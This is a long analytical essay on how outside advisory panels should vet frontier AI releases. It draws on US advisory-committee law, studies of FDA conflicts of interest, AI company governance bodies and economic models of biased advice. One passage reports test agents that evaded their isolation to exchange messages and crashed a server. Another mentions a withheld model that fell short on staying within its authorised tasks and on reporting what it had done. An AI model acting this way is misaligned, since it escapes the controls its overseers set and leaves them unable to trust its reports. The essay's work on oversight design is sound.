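In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a similar panel, the Climate Working Group, whose July report questioned how severe global warming is. The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. The administration then relied on the report when it proposed to revoke the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, according to EDF's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working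 Group” Violated Federal Law*. EDF, an environmental group, brought the case that led to the ruling.

On 30 January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, declared that the group was an advisory committee under the Act because it had given policy advice and not merely exchanged facts. The department had not denied holding closed meetings, keeping its records from the public or choosing an unbalanced group (Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*). The judge was satisfied that the department had by then released the records, but the report had already been in use for six months.

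In a dispute over vaccines, a court considered what balance means. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the government and replaced them with his own choices. Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that they would probably win their claim that the new committee was unbalanced. Only 6 of its 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). Murphy reasoned that non-experts could not represent the balance of views among scientists in the field, AJMC (2026) reported.

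His reasoning is useful for AI panels. A company could appoint one person who thinks AI is harmless and one who thinks it will kill everyone, and call the panel balanced, but it will be of little help if neither can understand a test report.

Murphy's remedy was clumsy, though, because blocking 13 of Kennedy's appointees left the committee too small to vote. It had cancelled two meetings by the time an appeals court heard the case on 6 October, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). One of the appeals judges complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them. Courts took months over both cases, while the government's order against Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a panel on AI releases needs its membership settled before anyone consults it.

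### Do advisers vote for the companies that pay them?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and it usually acts in line with their votes. Many of these experts do paid work for drug companies. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She estimated how the odds of a vote for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, varied with each kind of financial tie that members had reported.

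Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a chance of about 60%. People who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had the largest odds ratio, 4.97, which would mean a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

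The figure for advisory boards should worry anyone who designs a company's panel, because everyone on such a panel advises the company whose product they are judging. The comparison is loose, since the FDA's members had advised a company in private and then advised a regulator in public, while a company's panel advises only the company. But the fees and the familiarity with the company's staff are much the same.

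The study can't show that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire advisers who already like their drugs. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties might depend less on any one company, or might be more expert or more sceptical. She also warned that a biased doctor could collect extra ties to look impartial. Her data covered only the interests members had reported. She examined several kinds of tie, so a modest result like the 1.49 could be partly luck. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) notes that two earlier studies had found no significant relationship. Pham-Kanter had far more data, which may explain the difference.

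Later research is more mixed. Cooper and Golec (2019) also studied the FDA's drug committees, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*. They found a weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but the reverse under a broader definition. A member's expertise predicted their vote better than money did. After Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often, which nobody had intended.

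*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties are linked to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial ties as for other speakers. This may be partly because companies choose to help patients who have done well on their drugs attend. PharmaVoice reports an analysis of 1,481 testimonies in which 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, often because somebody had paid for their travel. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose such payments but doesn't require it.

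Seats reserved for stakeholders have a similar weakness. FDA drug committees usually include one patient and one consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced these representatives' roles in advocacy groups and the groups' donors for 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the sponsor of the drug under review, and often nobody mentioned the connection at the meeting.

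Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were but did not test whether they affected votes. They counted a group as free of company money if they could find no donors, so the true figures are probably higher. The FDA's disclosure form does little to reveal these ties, because the section where members should report them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention organisations.

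An AI panel that barred everyone with any tie to the industry would lose many of the people who know most about frontier models, and Cooper and Golec's results suggest it might not become stricter. It makes more sense to bar only the paid advisers and shareholders of the developer under review from voting, and to require everyone else to declare their fees, grants, shares and free access to models. Representatives should also declare who funds their organisations. Anyone who briefs the panel should make the same declarations, because the evidence against interested speakers is stronger than the evidence against interested members.

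### A model public record

Suppose a developer has a model that, like Claude Mythos Preview, finds serious flaws in widely used software. The developer asks a panel of nine whether to give the model to fifty organisations first. The record below is invented, including the votes and the dates.

| Line | Public record | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should about fifty organisations get the model now, while others wait for better safeguards? The developer wrote the question, and the panel added "about fifty" | The particular flaws that prompted it |
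| Evidence | Titles of all documents; names of all speakers and who invited them; anything the panel requested and did not receive | Test transcripts, unrepaired flaws and working attacks |
| Members | Nine names, with the expertise or the group for which each was appointed | Nothing |
| Interests | Each member's fees, shares, grants and model credits over three years, and the donors of any group represented | Relatives' names and private account details |
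| Vote | 6 to 3 for restricted access | Each member's vote, until the review date |
| Reasons | The model finds flaws faster than software makers can repair them, and no public model comes close | Success rates against particular systems |
| Dissent | Three members think fifty is too few, because small hospitals would stay exposed | The hospital systems they had in mind |
| Response | The developer accepts the advice but admits seventy organisations, ten of them hospitals, and explains why | Security arrangements at those organisations |
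| Review | The panel looks at the restriction and the annex again after 90 days, or sooner if a public model catches up | What has to happen before each passage can come out |

A panel should publish the exact question it was asked, because the wording can determine the answer. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of votes from 2010 to 2021, notes that the FDA put the same regulatory question to its committees in very different words, which may have influenced the votes. If the panel also publishes who drafted the question and whether the panel changed it, readers can at least suspect when the wording is loaded.

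A panel can also publish most of its reasons. It can say that a model breaks into hospital systems without saying how or which system is weakest. The biosecurity board did this in its 2012 report on the influenza papers. It is harder to decide whether to publish success rates. An overall figure helps the public judge how serious the danger is, but with a figure for each system, an attacker would know where to start.

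The developer should publish its response to the panel together with its decision. Meta normally has 60 days to answer its Oversight Board, which would be too long for a model that may reach the public next week. The record should also include what the developer actually did. The minutes of Britain's DSMA Committee sometimes omit what editors did.

Each passage in the annex needs its own condition for release. A software flaw can be made public once the software's owners have fixed it and users have had time to install the fix. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards may have to stay secret for as long as it works. The physicists who withheld their plutonium papers in 1941 had no review date. The annex should have one, and its passages should be published on that date unless someone gives a written reason to withhold them.

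The panel could publish a hash of the annex on the first day, so that anyone could later check that the released version is the one its members approved. It should add random text to the annex before computing the hash, a step that Charles Hoskinson left out in November.

Sometimes revealing that a panel gave advice gives too much away. If a panel announced that it had discussed a weakness in a particular code, other people would start looking for it. Silence can also be a clue, as it was for Soviet physicists in the 1940s. A panel can reduce both problems by publishing a record for every model it reviews, including routine ones, and attaching an annex to each record. In an emergency, it could withhold a whole record for a month and later report how often it had done so. FACA's yearly summary of closed meetings is a precedent for such a report.

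### Posturing and concealment

Members who expect newspapers to quote the record may give a dramatic warning instead of an accurate estimate, or avoid defending an unpopular company. The kind of record described above limits this because the panel keeps its discussion private, publishes written reasons that members have time to reconsider, and waits to release the names attached to the votes.

Keeping everything private would not solve the problem. OpenAI's council gave its advice in private, but its most colourful phrase still reached a newspaper. Public scrutiny can also improve people's behaviour. David Rothman of Columbia University expected a new federal database of payments to doctors to make some of them less willing to take money from drug companies (The Milbank Quarterly).

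Publishing the members' names is harder to defend, because it exposes them to attack, as a member of Google's council found in 2019. Panels should still do it, because outsiders can't check the interests of an anonymous adviser, and a person who can't stand public criticism is a poor choice for a panel on dangerous technology. Panels should also eventually publish how each member voted. Pham-Kanter needed both the members' votes and their declared interests to look for bias, so nobody will be able to repeat her study on AI panels if they never release their votes.

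Secrecy is the more serious problem because it has already hidden a captured panel. The public learned how often the Climate Working Group had met because a judge ordered the Energy Department to release its records. FACA does not cover a company's panel, so critics could not use the law to get such an order. A developer could also hide an embarrassing test result in the annex by calling it dangerous.

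To prevent this, the panel should decide what goes in the annex. The developer could object to publishing a passage if it named the harm that publication would cause, and someone with no stake in the release, such as a retired judge with security clearance, could read the passage and decide. The public record should list a heading for each item in the annex, so that readers know, for example, that it contains four pages on attacks against hospital systems.

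None of this would reveal a test that the developer never mentioned to the panel. Members can only record what they asked for and did not get, so they have to know what to ask for. At least one or two of them should therefore have run such tests themselves, preferably for a different company.

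## Who should decide, and how can a panel advise without taking over the decision?

Even a well-chosen panel that publishes a full record can have too little or too much influence over a release, depending largely on how much power it has. A developer may be free to ignore the panel's advice, may have to respond to it publicly, or may need the panel's consent. Byron Price took the job of wartime censor only after making sure that the responsibility would be his alone, and AI companies have mostly kept the final decision for themselves too.

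### Advice, answers and vetoes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of senior employees, not outsiders, and it only advises. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities, the group recommends safeguards for a new model and the company's leaders approve or reject them. The group can recommend going ahead, running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This process is quick and makes it clear who decides, but the public may never find out if the leaders reject a recommendation.

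The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, can't require anyone to adopt its recommendations. But federal law requires the secretary of transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board sends the secretary, with reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. The duty to respond probably explains only part of this, because the board also has its own investigators and a strong technical reputation, both of which a new panel on AI releases would lack.

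American universities need approval from an institutional review board for most federally funded research on human subjects. University officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one that it has rejected. They remain responsible for any study that goes ahead.

An AI company could sign a contract that gave an outside panel a similar veto. Schuett and colleagues point out that the panel couldn't force the company to obey, because the worst legal consequence would be a penalty for breach of contract. A company that expected to earn more than the penalty might pay it. They suggest that the contract could let the company's directors override the panel by the same voting majority the panel had reached. They expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful panel.

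### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has a veto. Its members are directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that sells ChatGPT, so the committee is not an outside panel. OpenAI agreed to the committee's powers in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and in return the state did not object to the company's restructuring.

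The agreement effectively gives the committee a right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On these matters, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a director.

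In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management puts in front of it, but the public still doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

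Not For Private Gain also expresses doubt that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members work part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the committee needs to be told about problems during testing. OpenAI employees had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could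 have intervened if somebody had told it, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

An earlier OpenAI board had the same problem. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within a week. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* quotes testimony from Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, that the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it will use its power to fire him too late or for the wrong reasons.

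The committee also has few members who are independent of the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the state requires at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off that board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, counts two such directors out of the foundation's eleven. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and it would be sensible to judge his own committee the same way.

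Later that month OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's safety judgments "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, also makes outside advice optional, saying that the company "may" ask external experts whether its safeguards are sufficient.

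Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different kind of power. As Anthropic described it in 2023, its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. (Christiano was one of the first five.) They are also entitled to advance notice of some major corporate changes, but nothing in the description lets them approve or block a particular model. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another senior officer made that decision, and the directors and trustees were to be told of it.

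A trustee who objected to a launch next week would therefore have to persuade the directors or help replace them, which takes much longer than a week. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust may still influence releases, because executives know who chooses the board, but this influence is hard to observe. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, also left the judgment to the company's own governance bodies.

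| Body | Members | Power over a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees | Recommends | Leaders can reject its advice privately |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the foundation | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Part-time, with no known staff |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outsiders with no financial stake | Indirect, by choosing directors | Too slow for a single launch |

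None of these bodies is an outside panel that advises on releases. A developer that added one would have to decide whether the panel should report to the executives, who know the model best, or to a body like Kolter's committee, which could use an independent source of information.

### What a verdict hides

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model. Release would bring a benefit of 10, and serious misuse would cause a loss of 100 in the same units. If the chance of misuse is *p*, release is worth 10 − 100*p* on average, so the developer should release the model if *p* is below 10% and restrict it if *p* is higher.

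The developer's panel agrees about the benefit but estimates the loss at 500. It therefore values release at 10 − 500*p*, so its limit is 2%.

| Chance of misuse | Value of release to the developer | Value by the panel's reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9 | +5 |
| 5% | +5 | −15 |
| 12% | −2 | −50 |

The panel and the developer would both release the model if the chance of harm were 1%, and both would restrict it at 12%. They disagree only between 2%, the panel's limit, and 10%, the developer's. If the panel finds that the chance is 5% and reports only "restrict", a developer that follows the advice gives up a gain of 5 by its own values. The panel has then made a decision that nobody gave it the power to make. If it reports the 5%, the developer can apply its own limit.

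A sensible developer can fall into this trap. Suppose it initially thinks any chance of danger from 0% to 20% is equally likely. After hearing "restrict", it can infer only that the chance is between 2% and 20%. The average of that range is 11%, which is above its limit, so it restricts the model. Over many such decisions, a verdict would be worth an average of 0.9 to it each time, compared with 2.5 if the panel gave the probability and 0 if it had no advice.

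The panel should still report that it puts the loss at 500 and explain why. Perhaps the developer counted only the lawsuits it might lose and left out the hospitals that attackers would shut down. If the developer finds the argument convincing, it can change its estimate. The panel would go wrong only if it built its own figure into a recommendation without saying so.

A third option can also resolve the disagreement. Suppose gated access would keep 7 of the 10 in benefits and cut the chance of misuse from 5% to 1%. It would be worth 6 to the developer, which is more than the 5 from full release, and 2 to the panel, which is more than nothing. Both should prefer it, but a panel that could answer only "release" or "restrict" would not have found it.

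### Can a panel keep its values out of the number?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave value judgments to someone else. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

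Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different levels of confidence that it is safe. Both users could apply their own thresholds to the same probability, whereas a single verdict would not suit them both. The same argument supports having a panel report a probability, such as 5%, instead of recommending "restrict".

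Rudner had anticipated the reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is not the same as accepting a further claim about that confidence. Jeffrey seems right, but he says little about how a scientist arrives at the number.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers more than once and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will make the chemical look more dangerous than one who counts none of them. The consequences of each error therefore matter when pathologists classify the slides, long before anyone states a conclusion.

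The developer's panel could have the same difficulty. Suppose it got its 5% from 200 simulated attempts at misuse, of which 10 clearly succeeded. If the panel also counted another 14 with doubtful results, the figure would be 12%, which is above the developer's limit. How the panel classified those 14 transcripts would therefore settle the decision. Someone who makes the value judgment that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm has a reason to count them as successes.

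Douglas is right that no number is free of values, but a panel can reduce the problem by reporting both figures and the rule that produced each. The developer can then look at the 14 transcripts itself. Such reporting helps less with choices that nobody notices, such as which attacks the testers thought of trying.

### Why an adviser might exaggerate

A panel that gives a probability can also misreport it to influence the decision. If it thinks the loss would be 500 and knows that the developer's limit is 10%, it can report 12% when it believes the probability is 5%. Economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something that the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision and can say anything without penalty.

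In the standard version, the danger of an AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every level is equally likely. The decider chooses how strict to be, also from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The adviser wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness they want.

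Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.1. If the decider believed every number it heard, the adviser would add 0.1 to the truth. The decider would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add more. The decider therefore can't rely on precise numbers, though a rough message can still be informative.

When the bias is 0.1, at most two messages can work. One means that the danger is below 0.3 and the other that it is above. The decider sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so neither message is better. The adviser does better with the low message when the danger is below 0.3 and with the high one when it is above, and so has no reason to lie.

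A cautious panel's low message, the reassurance, covers less than a third of the scale, and its high message, the warning, covers the rest. The reassurance is therefore more informative. If the panel's members wanted the model released, the warning would be more informative.

An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can send up to three different messages, and one with a bias of 0.01 can send up to seven. At 0.25 or more, the advice carries no information, because the adviser would give the same warning whatever the danger. The decider can also ignore the adviser at any level of bias, and the adviser then has no reason to say anything useful.

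Exaggeration hurts the adviser as well. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the decider's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice. The adviser's average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the adviser could credibly promise to tell the truth. A panel with strong opinions therefore has a selfish reason to publish its test results and methods, because others can then check that it hasn't exaggerated its findings.

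The model also supports an argument against keeping panels advisory. If the decider let the adviser choose, the strictness would always be 0.1 too high, and the decider's loss would be 0.01, a third of its loss from taking advice. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in this version of the model, the decider does better by handing over the decision than by taking advice whenever the bias is small enough for advice to be informative at all.

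But this result assumes that the adviser knows the danger exactly, that the bias is known and that nobody can check the adviser's claims. A part-time panel knows less about the model than the developer does, and outsiders can check some of the panel's claims. The developer would also remain responsible to customers and courts for a decision it had handed to the panel. The argument for delegation is much stronger for a narrow technical matter, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack, where the panel knows more and its values matter less.

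The developer is an adviser too, since it tells the panel about the model. It is usually biased towards release, so it may leave some information out. Paul Milgrom found in 1981 that a seller who can hide facts but not invent them will reveal everything to a buyer who assumes the worst about whatever is missing. A panel can likewise assume the worst about any test result it knows the developer is withholding.

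### How often do deciders follow advice?

The best figures come from the FDA's drug committees, whose advice the agency is free to reject. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between FDA Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the agency disagreed with its committees 22% of the time from 2008 to 2015. The agency was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of these disagreements. It was more likely to disagree when the committee's members were divided.

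Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's action matched 88% of committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved a new drug 97% of the time when a committee voted for it, but turned one down only 67% of the time when a committee voted against it. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the agency was usually stricter than the committees. One possible reason is that a company can submit more data after an initial refusal, so a longer follow-up will find more approvals.

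These figures do not show that the committees had taken over the agency's decisions. If two judges decide yes-or-no cases independently and each is right 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases (both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%). The FDA and its committees read much of the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored every vote.

The FDA also chooses which drugs to ask its advisory committees about, and figures on how often it rejects their advice don't show when it stops asking. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs.

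The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is an exception. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline. On the main question, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it removed a protein from the brain and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues. The FDA had kept control of the decision, but it had not asked the committee about the reasoning it eventually used.

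George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Later scholars found it too easy to call any decision an industry liked a case of this kind of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test with three parts, none of which is established by a high rate of agreement. An accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

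In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever knows more. A busy executive who approves everything a well-informed panel recommends has only formal authority. That may be reasonable if the panel is usually right and the executive would notice when it wasn't. But the panel has taken over the decision once the executive no longer could or would refuse its recommendations.

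A developer could test whether a panel is informing its decision or taking it over by writing down its provisional decision, and the highest chance of misuse it would accept, before hearing from the panel. If the developer had planned to release the model and the panel's evidence raises the estimated chance of misuse from 5% to 12%, the panel has informed the decision. If the estimate stays at 5% and the developer restricts the model anyway, it should be able to explain what else changed. If it can't, the most likely reason is that it was afraid to disagree with the panel.

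### What useful advice requires, and what it costs

A specific person has to receive the panel's advice and decide. At OpenAI, the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board committee all have a role in approving a release, so each might assume that another has checked the difficult part. Naming one person to decide prevents this, but that person may be wrong, or may give in to pressure that a group would have resisted.

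The panel also needs a narrow question with a list of options. The FDA's question about aducanumab was narrow, but it left out the argument that mattered most. A developer should therefore tell its panel the reason it expects to act on, and consult the panel again if that reason changes. A narrow question can also keep members from raising a danger they discover, so they need the right to add a note on anything else that worries them. Extra consultations and notes take time before a launch.

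Panel members should state probabilities, preferably as ranges, for a defined event and period. "A 3% to 8% chance that someone uses this model in a successful attack on a hospital within a year" is much more useful than "significant risk". But misuse on that scale is rare, so it could take many years to learn whether a panel's estimates are accurate. Companies may also dislike having the number in writing, because after an attack a lawyer could tell the court that the company had released the model despite an estimated 5% chance of such an attack.

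Recording dissent shows the decider how far the members agree, but it also lets a developer who dislikes the advice quote the members who disagreed with it. It is best to ask members for their estimates before they talk to each other. The FDA used to have committee members vote one after another and in 2007 switched to simultaneous votes. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the change to measure how far members had copied each other. They estimated that about half were willing to vote against their own view if earlier votes went the other way, although only about 9% of votes changed for this reason.

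Requiring a developer to respond to a panel's advice makes good advice embarrassing to ignore, but it doesn't guarantee a good response, as Harold Wilson's answer to the Radcliffe inquiry showed in 1967. It also puts pressure on the developer to follow advice it thinks is wrong, because only refusing requires an explanation. Requiring the developer to give reasons for accepting advice too would partly correct that imbalance, but would add paperwork.

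Decision-makers need more than one source of advice, but two panels with the same bias may be no better than one. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the Crawford and Sobel model to two advisers. They found that a decision-maker who consults the advisers in turn never gains from using both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. A developer could hear from security researchers who worry about misuse and from hospitals that want to use the model to repair their own systems. Consulting both doubles the work, lets more people see sensitive details, and allows the developer to follow whichever adviser it agreed with from the start.

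Finally, advice should expire. The biosecurity board reversed its advice on the influenza papers in about three months, and AI models change at least as fast. An expiry date prompts the developer to consult the panel again when the evidence is out of date. But somebody must decide beforehand what happens to the restriction if the developer doesn't do so. If it lapses along with the advice, a developer that wants to release the model only has to wait, but if it continues, it can be forgotten and last for years.

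### When should a panel have a veto?

All of these conditions rest on the assumption that the decider wants to make a good decision but lacks information. A developer that profits from release may already have all the information it needs. In the earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of misuse, suppose that misuse would cause society losses of 500, of which the developer would bear only 100. Release is then worth 5 to the developer but −15 when everyone's losses are counted. Even if the panel honestly reports the 5% and the 500, a selfish developer will release the model.

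This is the best argument for a binding veto. It is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and weaker when the developer could still filter or withdraw the model later.

If a law made the developer pay the whole 500, the developer's own limit would fall to 2%, and honest advice would be enough without a veto. But no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and courts may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms and leaves the largest ones uncovered.

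A panel with a veto has its own bias toward refusal, because people will blame it for an attack that follows an approval but seldom for the benefits that a refusal prevented. Suppose users would gain 40 from the model, on top of the developer's 10. Then release is worth 50 − 500 × 5%, or 25, to society. A panel that thinks only about misuse would still block it. Only the developer would complain, and everyone would suspect that its motive was money. A veto also gives competitors more reason to try to capture the panel, as Stigler's theory would predict.

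Anyone with a veto shares final authority, so like any accountable decision-maker, they need full-time staff and access to the model, and they need to publish their reasons and answer to somebody who can remove them. Kolter's committee has a veto but, as far as outsiders can tell, no full-time staff. The federal agency that Dario Amodei proposed would probably have both, so it would be better suited to hold a veto than a part-time panel that a company picked.

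Until such a body exists, a developer could let its outside panel delay a release once, for thirty days, if two-thirds of the members put the chance of serious misuse above a limit agreed beforehand. The developer's directors could end the delay early, but only by a recorded vote with published reasons. Delaying a release has drawbacks, but it would let the panel run the test it had asked for and not received. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.
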